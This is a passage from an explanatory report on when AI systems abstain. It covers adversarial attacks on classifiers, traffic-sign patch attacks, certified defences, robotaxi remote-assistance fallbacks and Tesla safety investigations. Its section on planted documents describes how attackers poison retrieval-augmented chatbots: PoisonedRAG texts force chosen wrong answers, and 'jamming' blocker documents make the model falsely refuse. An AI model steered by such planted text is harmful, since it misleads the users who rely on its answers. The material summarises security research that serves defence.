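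Robust error with rejection doesn't count abstaining on an altered image as an error, however slight the alteration, so it can hide how easily an attacker can cause abstention. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT, an earlier method for training classifiers to abstain, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4. CCAT abstained on only 1.8% of unaltered digits, and its robust error with rejection was 24.5%, which looks good for such large changes. But an attacker could make it abstain on 99.3% of the digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.02.

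The result means that an attacker who only wants the classifier to stop answering can nearly always succeed. Ordinary camera noise wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because an attacker has to choose these tiny changes deliberately.

Chen and colleagues therefore charge for abstentions according to the size r of the alteration. They call this stratified rejection. A wrong answer costs 1, and so does abstaining on an unaltered image. One version, the step loss, also charges 1 for abstaining on alterations up to a chosen fraction of ε and nothing beyond that. Another, the ramp loss, falls gradually:

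charge for abstaining = (1 − r/ε)^t

A larger t makes the penalty fall faster. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) earlier used a fixed penalty c for every abstention, whether or not anyone had altered the input. Kato and colleagues set c above 0 and, with two labels, below 0.5, the limit that follows from Chow's rule.

| Size of alteration, as a share of ε | Charge in Tramèr's definition | Step loss, cut-off at 10% | Ramp loss, t = 2 | Flat charge |
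|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | c |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | c |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | c |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |

For each image, the total robust loss is the worst result that the attacker can cause, whether that is a wrong answer or a costly abstention. Chen and colleagues also designed a method called CPR, which abstains when it can find a slightly different image that would get a different label. An image like that lies close to the boundary between two labels, where altered images often end up. These are the average losses on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel:

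| Method | Abstention free on altered images | Step loss, cut-off at 5% | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| CPR | 9.6% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

A penalty for abstaining on the slightest alterations worsened CCAT's score from respectable to almost the worst possible, but hardly changed CPR's. CPR did worse than some older methods in one test, where the attacks on MNIST were weaker and the ramp loss penalised it for rejecting altered digits that the others classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, CPR's loss was 42.9% even without a penalty for abstaining, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method.

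The stratified penalty assumes that abstaining is more excusable when the alteration is large. This makes it better for judging whether the classifier should have been able to answer, since nobody can read a sign that someone has painted over. But a car that can't determine the speed limit has the same problem whether the alteration was large or small, so a flat penalty better measures the loss of service.

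### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as answering correctly

Researchers often assumed that recognising an altered image would be much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a classifier with an abstain option passes the test with rejection on an image x for alterations up to ε. It can then serve to build a classifier that never abstains and is right for alterations up to ε/2:

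1. The new classifier receives an altered image that is at most ε/2 from x, and runs the old classifier on it.
2. If the old classifier gives a label, that label is right, because the image is within ε of x.
3. If the old classifier abstains, the new one searches all images within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the old classifier accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is that close.
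4. Whatever accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the old classifier's label for it is also right.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, but can correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier that is right for alterations up to ε/2 can be turned into one that either answers correctly or abstains for alterations up to ε. The new classifier abstains whenever the old one gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of the input. But it also abstains on some unaltered images, so its accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the old classifier's accuracy under attack.

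No computer could carry out the search in step 3 exactly for a modern neural network, because there are far too many nearby images. The proof is still a useful check on published claims, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr applied the proof to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for alterations up to 2.9, measured by another kind of distance. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for alterations up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%.

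Tramèr thinks it more likely that these researchers' tests were too easy than that they had made a breakthrough without noticing, because most of them had tried only fixed attacks and not ones adapted to the detector. Researchers claimed that another detector resisted alterations larger than the average distance between a digit in MNIST and the nearest digit of a different kind. At that distance, an attacker can often replace one digit with another.

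The factor of two still matters. Tramèr also compares defences with mathematically proven accuracy on CIFAR-10. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the best proven accuracy is 33% without an abstain option and 37% with one. Halving the permitted change raises the accuracy without an abstain option to 39%.

These figures depend on free abstention. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for classifiers with two labels, in which abstaining counts as an error for alterations up to αε and is free beyond that. They start with an ordinary classifier and make it abstain within a distance δε of its decision boundary. Its error is then no higher than the ordinary classifier's robust error at a distance of

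max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes both terms equal to (1 + α)ε/2. When no abstentions on altered images are penalized, α is 0 and the distance is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. The distance rises to 0.75ε when α is 0.5, and to ε when α is 1, where the option to abstain no longer helps. Chen and colleagues show that for some kinds of data no classifier can do better than this bound. Much of the apparent benefit of abstaining under attack therefore comes from not penalizing it.

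Tramèr's argument does not cover stickers and other patches, which change a small area of an image as much as the attacker likes. The proof requires that two steps of ε/2 never go further than ε, but patches don't guarantee this. If one patch turns x into a second image, and another patch elsewhere turns that into a third, the third differs from x in two places, which may be more than the attacker could have changed.

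### Hiding a traffic sign and inventing one

Patches are the more realistic threat to a car's camera. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign without any warning, while an appearing attack causes a false match. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They reproduced three published attacks, prepared each with two public detection models, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times.

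Only two combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three failures are weak evidence about a single combination, since an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The 84 failures in 90 runs are much stronger evidence that attacks prepared on public models rarely work on these cars.

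Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is a design they call spatial memorisation. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

This kind of memory affects the two attacks in opposite ways. The hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. The appearing attack has to work only once. If f₁ to f_m are the chances of success at each of m such moments, and the moments are independent, then

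chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × ... × f_m

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × ... × (1 − f_m)

An attack with a 50% chance of working at each of five moments hides a sign only 3% of the time, because it has to work at all five. It makes a nonexistent sign appear 97% of the time, because it only has to work once. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over video frames, which gives 50% for both.

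The researchers then recalculated the results of attacks on public models. For one pair of attacks from the same earlier paper, the hiding attack looked stronger than the appearing attack when measured frame by frame. When the attacker knew the detection model, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames. Once the researchers accounted for the car's memory, its success rate fell to 45.1%, while the appearing attack's was 87.6%. When the attacker didn't know the model, the rates with memory were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. The researchers calculated these rates from the formulas and did not test appearing attacks on the four cars.

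Memory explains less of what happened to the cars than the calculation suggests. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The cars' detectors also probably differ too much from the public models for the attacks to transfer. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because the same sticker in the same light tends to succeed at every distance or fail at every distance. Finally, the cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it throughout that approach only 10% of the time, but would succeed 66% of the time at 30 mph, when the approach takes about four seconds.

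Remembering signs makes sense because they don't move. The method doesn't transfer easily to pedestrians, since a car that remembered every pedestrian where it last detected them would soon brake for people who had moved away. Memory also makes a fabricated sign more harmful, because the car retains a single false detection until it passes the spot. A designer could let the car forget a sign if it has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing, but then a hiding attack could make it forget a real sign.

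### Certified recovery and certified detection

Tests can show only that a defence resists the attacks someone has tried. Certified defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind, such as any patch up to a certain size anywhere in the image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define the two main guarantees for an image x and all its patched versions x′:

- **Certified recovery:** the system gives every x′ the same label as x.
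- **Certified detection:** the system gives x′ the same label as x or raises an alert.

If the label for the unaltered image was right, the first guarantees the right answer and the second guarantees either the right answer or an alert. A certificate doesn't establish that the label was right. A classifier can be wrong about an image and still pass the certification, as *PatchCensor* (2021) points out, and the proof then guarantees that no patch will change the wrong answer.

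A system can achieve recovery by classifying many small pieces of an image separately and returning the label with the most votes. Suppose five pieces all get the label "panda", and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most two of them. Even if the attacker changes both votes to "cat", panda still wins by three to two. In general, if a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, the leading label is safe when it is ahead by more than 2Δ votes, since each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to a rival. However, small pieces are harder to recognise, so the method is less accurate on ordinary images.

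Detection often works by covering parts of the image:

1. The system makes copies of the image and masks a different area in each, so that any permitted patch would lie entirely under at least one mask.
2. If the classifier gives the same label to the unaltered image and to every masked copy, the image is certified.
3. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the label, one copy has a mask over the whole patch. That copy is identical to the same copy of the unaltered image, so it still gets the original label.
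4. The labels now disagree, and the system raises an alert.

The alert doesn't show which label is right. To find the right label, the system can add a second mask to each copy and look for a copy whose label never changes, because the second mask makes no difference if the first already hides the patch.

Guarantees can also cover only part of an image. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) applies certified recovery and certified detection to systems that label every pixel. In one example, a patch over 1% of a street scene changes the labels elsewhere in the scene. Certified recovery protects part of a building and part of the road, while certified detection covers most of the building.

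Certified detection doesn't limit how often an attacker can set off alerts. A patch may leave the final label unchanged but make one masked copy disagree, so the system raises an alert about a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues define a stronger guarantee, called unwavering certification, under which no permitted patch can change the label or trigger an alert. Their method runs two recovery defences and compares the results. It gave this guarantee, with the right label, for up to 78.8% of images in CIFAR-10 but only up to 44.7% in ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. For more than half of ImageNet, the method can't rule out that a small patch would make the classifier abstain or answer wrongly, though this doesn't prove that such a patch exists.

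Engineers can compute certificates in advance for unaltered images, but a running system can't use them to decide whether to trust a new image, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, addresses this problem. It proves that the earlier masking methods can never certify an image in which a patch has changed the label, even if those methods certified the unaltered version. Its new method uses up to four masks at a time. If masking doesn't change the label, the method treats the image as unaltered. If it finds one mask under which the label stays the same whatever else is covered, it treats the image as having one patch and returns the label from that masked copy. In other cases it still returns a label but doesn't certify it.

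With patches of 16 pixels, MRCert's guarantee for patched images covered 35.1% of ImageNet, while a leading earlier method covered none. This is an advance because the user gets a certificate for the image the system actually receives. The proof assumes that an input has at most one patch, so it doesn't cover an attack with two stickers. A system that acted only on certified labels could still have to abstain on about two-thirds of the images.

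### Planted documents

In document search, an attacker can plant text instead of a sticker. The equivalent of an appearing attack is a document that leads the language model to a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonedRAG* on collections with millions of texts. With five planted texts per targeted question, the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages that best match the question. The defences the researchers tried, including rewording the question and filtering out duplicate or odd-looking text, were not enough.

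The planted texts are misleading context, like the altered passages in Setiawan's GRAB-RAG benchmark, but they can fill all five places in a typical search result, which leaves no room for true passages.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied attacks with the opposite aim. They added a single "blocker" document to a collection so that the system would retrieve it for a particular question and then decline to answer, with a reply suggesting that it lacked the information or that an answer would be unsafe. This attack, which they call jamming, worked on several language models, and the attacker did not need to know which model the target used. They also found that existing safety tests for language models do not measure vulnerability to jamming.

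Suppose someone plants a document about parental leave in the company's collection. If the document makes the chatbot say that employees get 52 weeks, an employee may plan around the wrong figure, but HR will probably notice when she applies. If it makes the chatbot reply that it has no information, the reply looks like an ordinary abstention, and the company may never learn that the policy was in the collection. Staff can detect this with the test queries described earlier if one of them asks about parental leave, because the chatbot will fail to answer a question it used to answer.

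A defence against planted documents that cause wrong answers can make it easier to cause abstention, and vice versa. If the chatbot abstains whenever two passages disagree, an attacker can block an answer by planting one document that gives a different number of weeks. If the chatbot always picks the most common answer, one contrary document has little effect, but five that give the same wrong answer can outnumber the correct ones.

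*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach with a system called RobustRAG. The language model answers from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage therefore can't affect how the model reads the others, much as a patch can't affect pieces of an image it doesn't touch. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that the answer will stay accurate if the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages.

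Answering from each passage separately and then voting can also limit jamming. Suppose that six of ten passages give 26 weeks, three contain no number and one is a blocker. If the system ignores passages that produce no answer, it ignores the blocker too and still answers 26 weeks. But this works only when several passages contain the correct answer. If there is only one official leave policy, a single planted passage with another figure produces a tie, and five would win the vote. Voting is therefore better suited to facts that many websites repeat than to private documents. A company can defend against both attacks more directly by restricting who can add policies to the index.

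### Abstention as the attacker's aim

An attack that makes a system abstain is a denial-of-service attack, like flooding a website with requests until it stops responding. The attacker only has to stop the system from giving the right answer, without making it give a wrong one. Robust error with rejection counts such an attack as unsuccessful, so a system designed to lower that measure may become easier to force into abstaining.

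Researchers can measure the risk of denial of service by reporting robust error under both definitions. Standard robust error counts the inputs on which an attacker can cause either a wrong answer or an abstention. Robust error with rejection counts only those on which the attacker can cause a wrong answer. The difference is the share of inputs on which the attacker can cause only an abstention. For CCAT, this is about 75% of the digits, even if an attacker seeking an abstention is limited to a twentieth of the permitted change. The equivalent figure for CPR is about 0.1%.

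Chen and colleagues use the example of a car that rejects an altered speed limit sign and needs a person to set the speed. One such intervention is a minor nuisance, but an attacker may be able to cause enough of them to overload the human fallback. If every car of one model stops when it can't read a sign, a single sticker on a sign could block the road.

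## What happens after a system abstains

When a system abstains, it passes the decision to someone or something else, so abstaining helps only if the recipient can make a better decision in time. For example, a car that can't detect whether a traffic light is working has several possible fallbacks.

| Fallback | Time needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more data | A tenth of a second for another camera image | The new image has the same glare |
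| Use a second system | Almost none if it is already running | It makes the same mistake, or it disagrees and nothing settles which is right |
| Stop | About 7 seconds and 67 metres, braking gently from 45 mph | The stopped car blocks the road or is in danger itself |
| Ask the driver | A few seconds | The driver isn't paying attention |
| Ask a remote agent | Seconds, or minutes if there is a queue | Nobody is free, the connection drops or the answer is wrong |

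A system can try these in turn, but the last one has to work without human help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck that gets no reply to its request carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies, Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without human guidance.

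A chatbot can stop more easily than a self-driving vehicle, which may block a road. It tells the employee that it can't answer her question about parental leave and passes the question to HR, though she may wait a day for a reply.

### How many people a fallback needs

The average number of remote agents at work at any moment is

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request / 60

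If 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour and each request takes an agent half a minute, 50 agents are busy on average. The operator needs more than 50, because requests don't arrive evenly. If the cars send requests independently, the number in progress varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about √50, or 7, so 70 agents would be enough over 99% of the time.

These fleet and staff numbers resemble those of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In a letter published alongside Aurora's, Waymo told Markey that it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide. It said that agents normally reply within seconds and that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. Neither Waymo nor any of the other six companies disclosed how often their vehicles send requests, so outsiders can't check whether 70 agents are enough.

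Older figures from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, allow a rough check of the formula. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, quoting CNBC, gives one agent for every 15 to 20 cars. Each agent was therefore busy 30–80% of the time, which is consistent with Cruise's claim that agents answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds.

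### The San Francisco power cut

The estimate of 70 agents depends on cars needing help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

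Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each drive for two minutes and then need a 30-second check by an agent. At 24 requests per car per hour, they would keep 200 agents busy. If only 70 agents are available, they can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every seven minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for about five.

| Change | Time stopped per request | Share of time stopped |
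|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 minutes | 72% |
| Twice as many agents | 1.6 minutes | 44% |
| Half as many requests | 3.1 minutes | 44% |

In practice, the situation can be worse than the calculation, because a waiting car may stop others from moving. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car's request separately.

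In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest staff had to retrieve the car. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The number of cars that stalled may be lower than the number of stops, because one car could stop several times, but both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, report the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

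According to SFCTA, Waymo cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services, including one that spent 53 minutes on hold. That line was the fallback for a stalled car, and its queue had filled up too. Starting in July 2026, a California law required companies to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds.

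Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the software also determined how many requests the agents received. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and says it has improved staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March 2026, it would not say how many staff it had added.

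Sharing information about a power cut is more efficient than answering the same question hundreds of times, but an error in the shared information can affect every car at once. A car told that all the lights in a district are out still has to detect when one comes back on.

### When the human gives the wrong answer

The fallback can also make a confident error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

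There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but its preliminary account makes clear that the car stopped correctly, sent the right query and then received a wrong answer.

A different problem had led Waymo to recall its software a month earlier. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a software fault had contributed to cases in which cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then kept going. Waymo updated the software in November and said the new version performed better than human drivers in these situations. A better detector would not necessarily have prevented the January incident, because a person overrode the uncertainty that had made the car wait.

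Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, which is too short to matter when the bus is stationary. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or just made a mistake.

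The office's other criticism is stronger. Waymo says that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but this car did not. A car can easily reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is harder for the car to reject an answer to a question its software could not answer.

The software could still combine the agent's answer with its own estimate. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that there is an active school bus, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. A "no" reduces the odds of an active bus from 9:1 to 9:99, or about 8%. That is much too high for driving past children, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. It could accept a single "yes", because a wrong "yes" only makes it wait. Asking twice uses more of the agents' time, and two agents watching the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

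A correct answer can fail as well if it doesn't reach the person who acts, as with the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School.

### Taking over with and without a warning

In a car with partial automation, the driver is the fallback and has to supervise at all times. The car can abstain by sending a takeover request, or it can fail silently. After a request, the driver has to look at the road, work out what is wrong and act. If the car fails silently, the driver must first notice that something is wrong, and may lose more time waiting to see whether the car will respond.

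Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver experienced six, three with a hazard in plain view and three with one that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Half drove by day and half at night. The researchers also divided the drivers among four windscreen displays:

- no additional information
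- boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- the path that the car planned to take
- both the boxes and the path

The car never gave a warning. When it displayed boxes around pedestrians and vehicles, the only sign of a failure was a missing box, and when it displayed its path, the only sign was that the line ran through the hazard.

Drivers took over before the collision in about 85% of the events, on average 1.1 seconds before impact. They had been able to see the hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked car, for at least 8 seconds. They took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones.

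The success rate is probably too optimistic. A takeover counted as successful if the driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough before impact, at which point the simulator paused. But 1.1 seconds before hitting a stationary object, a car braking immediately at 7 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 34 mph. The drivers had also practised one silent failure and then faced six more in a single drive, so they had more reason to be alert than someone whose car has worked perfectly for months. The results cover 218 events, fewer than the 288 expected from 48 drivers with six failures each.

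None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than those with no display, and drivers who reported more awareness succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by improving awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so having just avoided a crash may have led some to give higher ratings. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving, reporting lower awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion.

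The experiment had no group that received takeover requests, so it can't show how much time a request saves. The earlier studies that the paper summarises made other comparisons. In one, by Louw and colleagues, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often. In another, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving the car themselves. According to the paper, most work on takeovers has focused on requests. Measuring the benefit of a request directly would take an experiment in which similar drivers meet the same hazards, some with a request and some without.

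### Learning to defer

The systems described so far abstain when their own confidence is low. But the human who takes over may be no better at those cases, and may be better at some that the system would answer. Learning to defer trains a system to hand over the cases that the human is more likely than the system to get right. The table uses invented figures for medical scans to compare this method with a fixed rule that abstains below 80% confidence.

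| Scan | System's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Fixed rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred | 65% | 55% | Abstain | Answer |
| Rare condition | 65% | 90% | Abstain | Defer |
| Subtle shadow | 85% | 97% | Answer | Defer |

The method has a limit when the scan is blurred. The system is more likely than the doctor to be right, but neither is reliable, so the best response is to take another scan.

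To learn this, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the human's answer. A method published by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020 gives the system one more output, "defer", alongside the usual labels. The outputs are shares that add up to 1. For each past case, training tries to reduce

loss = −log(share for the right label) − h × log(share for "defer")

where h is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The system is therefore rewarded for deferring only on cases like those the human got right. Suppose that for some kind of scan, 70% are harmless and 30% show cancer, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The shares that minimise the average loss are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the doctor reads the scan. In general, the system defers when the doctor's chance of being right is higher than that of its own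 best answer. If the doctor's time is expensive, the designer can require a larger difference.

Google DeepMind (2023) presented a simpler version for medicine called CoDoC, developed with Google Research. CoDoC uses the diagnostic AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses from past cases to learn at which scores the clinicians do better than the AI. It doesn't change the AI or use the images. On a large set of past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual process, in which two people read each scan and a third settles disagreements. The share of missed cancers stayed the same.

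In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule based on confidence scores could have helped much, because the scores did not separate out the cases that clinicians judged better than the AI did. All these tests used records of past decisions in hypothetical settings, so they can't show how clinicians would perform if they received only the cases that the AI passed on.

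More recent work drops the assumption that the human's accuracy stays the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) concerns people who become tired, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns people whose reliability changes over time. The second paper cites a 2010 study in which long workdays made radiologists less accurate at detecting abnormalities. If a doctor is right 97% of the time in the morning but 83% in the evening, the system should defer the subtle shadow in the morning and assess it itself in the evening. Deferring too many cases can also tire the doctor, which makes later deferrals less useful.

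### Too many abstentions

Abstaining too often can make people ignore a system's warnings or switch it off. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. If a driver ignores most warnings, the monitor's detection rate overstates the protection it gives:

misses dealt with = misses that set off a warning × warnings that the driver heeds

A monitor that catches more misses can be less useful if its false warnings lead the driver to ignore it. In a hypothetical example, a driver who heeds 30% of the warnings from a monitor that catches 95% of misses responds to 28.5% of the misses. If another monitor catches only 60% but gives so few false warnings that the driver heeds 80% of them, the driver responds to 48%. The lidar monitor TRIM could cause this problem, because most of its warnings were false when it was set to catch nearly every frame with a miss.

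Engineers and managers also react to unwanted caution. For example, Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and British police chiefs reversed an increase in the threshold on their face search software.

Waymo's confirmation checks are a milder example. The company told Markey that its cars may send a request even when they can confidently proceed. This causes little delay when an agent replies within seconds. In the power cut, a car could wait minutes for a reply and block a junction, so the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule was much higher than on an ordinary day. A car should therefore account for the length of the queue before sending a request.

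Records of past requests can help an operator decide which checks to remove. If agents correct the car once in 1,000 requests, the check is worth keeping only if the error it prevents is more than 1,000 times as bad as having to ask. That is probably true of passing a school bus, but may not be of crossing an empty junction where the lights are out.

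## Counting and reporting the two kinds of error

An operator can learn from a system's errors only if someone notices them. A false match usually leads to an action that someone can check, such as when a car brakes on an empty road or police stop the wrong man. A silent miss leads to no action, so it leaves no record unless harm follows or someone looks for it.

Records therefore tend to contain too few misses, and mostly those that did harm. Two US investigations of Tesla illustrate the problem.

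### Two investigations of Tesla

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Teslas that slowed sharply for no visible reason, a problem many drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation in June 2026, lists about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the pavement. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

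The other investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-supervised assistance system that relies on cameras. FSD includes software that should detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and warn the driver. The warning is a form of abstention. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

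| | Braking for no reason | Failing to detect poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation number | PE22002 | PE24031, now EA26002 |
| What prompted it | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports |
| Vehicles covered at the time | 695,000 | 2,410,002 |
| Incidents from complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 0 |
| All incidents | About 25,900 | 9 |
| Crashes | 0 | 9 |
| Outcome | Closed in June 2026 | Upgraded in March 2026 |

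The complaints row shows most clearly that one kind of error is easier for drivers to notice than the other. Over a thousand drivers complained to NHTSA about braking they had felt, but none of the nine visibility incidents came from a complaint. If FSD loses track of the car ahead in low sun and the driver happens to brake in time, she may never learn that anything went wrong.

The comparison doesn't show that false braking is harmless or that misses usually end in a crash. NHTSA opened the second investigation because of four crash reports and then looked for similar crashes, so its list excludes cases in which FSD failed to detect glare on an empty road and nothing happened. The complaint count is also unreliable. Complaints rose from 99 to 314 in the first seven weeks of 2022, and NHTSA notes that they coincided with a recall and media coverage.

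The vehicles, software and years also differ. Dividing the incidents by the number of vehicles would not make the counts comparable, because a car that drives 20,000 miles a year with the system on has far more chances to make an error than one that hardly uses it. For the second investigation, the relevant denominator is the distance driven with FSD on in poor visibility.

In mid-2021 Tesla began to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone, a change mentioned in both investigations. NHTSA found that some of the data on unexpected braking aligned with the change, and Tesla developed its software for detecting poor visibility when it made the switch. Removing radar may therefore have affected both kinds of error, but neither document establishes how much.

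Even the count of crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash about seven months after it happened. A separate investigation is examining delays in crash reporting, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

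Tesla began updating the detection software the day after it submitted that report. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it said publicly that a new method of processing camera data, direct photon counting, eliminated the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed this method or in which cars. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgraded investigation, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla entre dans une*, which cites Reuters.

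In its letter of July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how long after the warning it switches itself off. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

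Answers to NHTSA's other questions would supply some of the missing counts. The agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, a list of the conditions the system cannot recognise, and the numbers of right and wrong decisions by the software that detects poor visibility. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility led to more misses.

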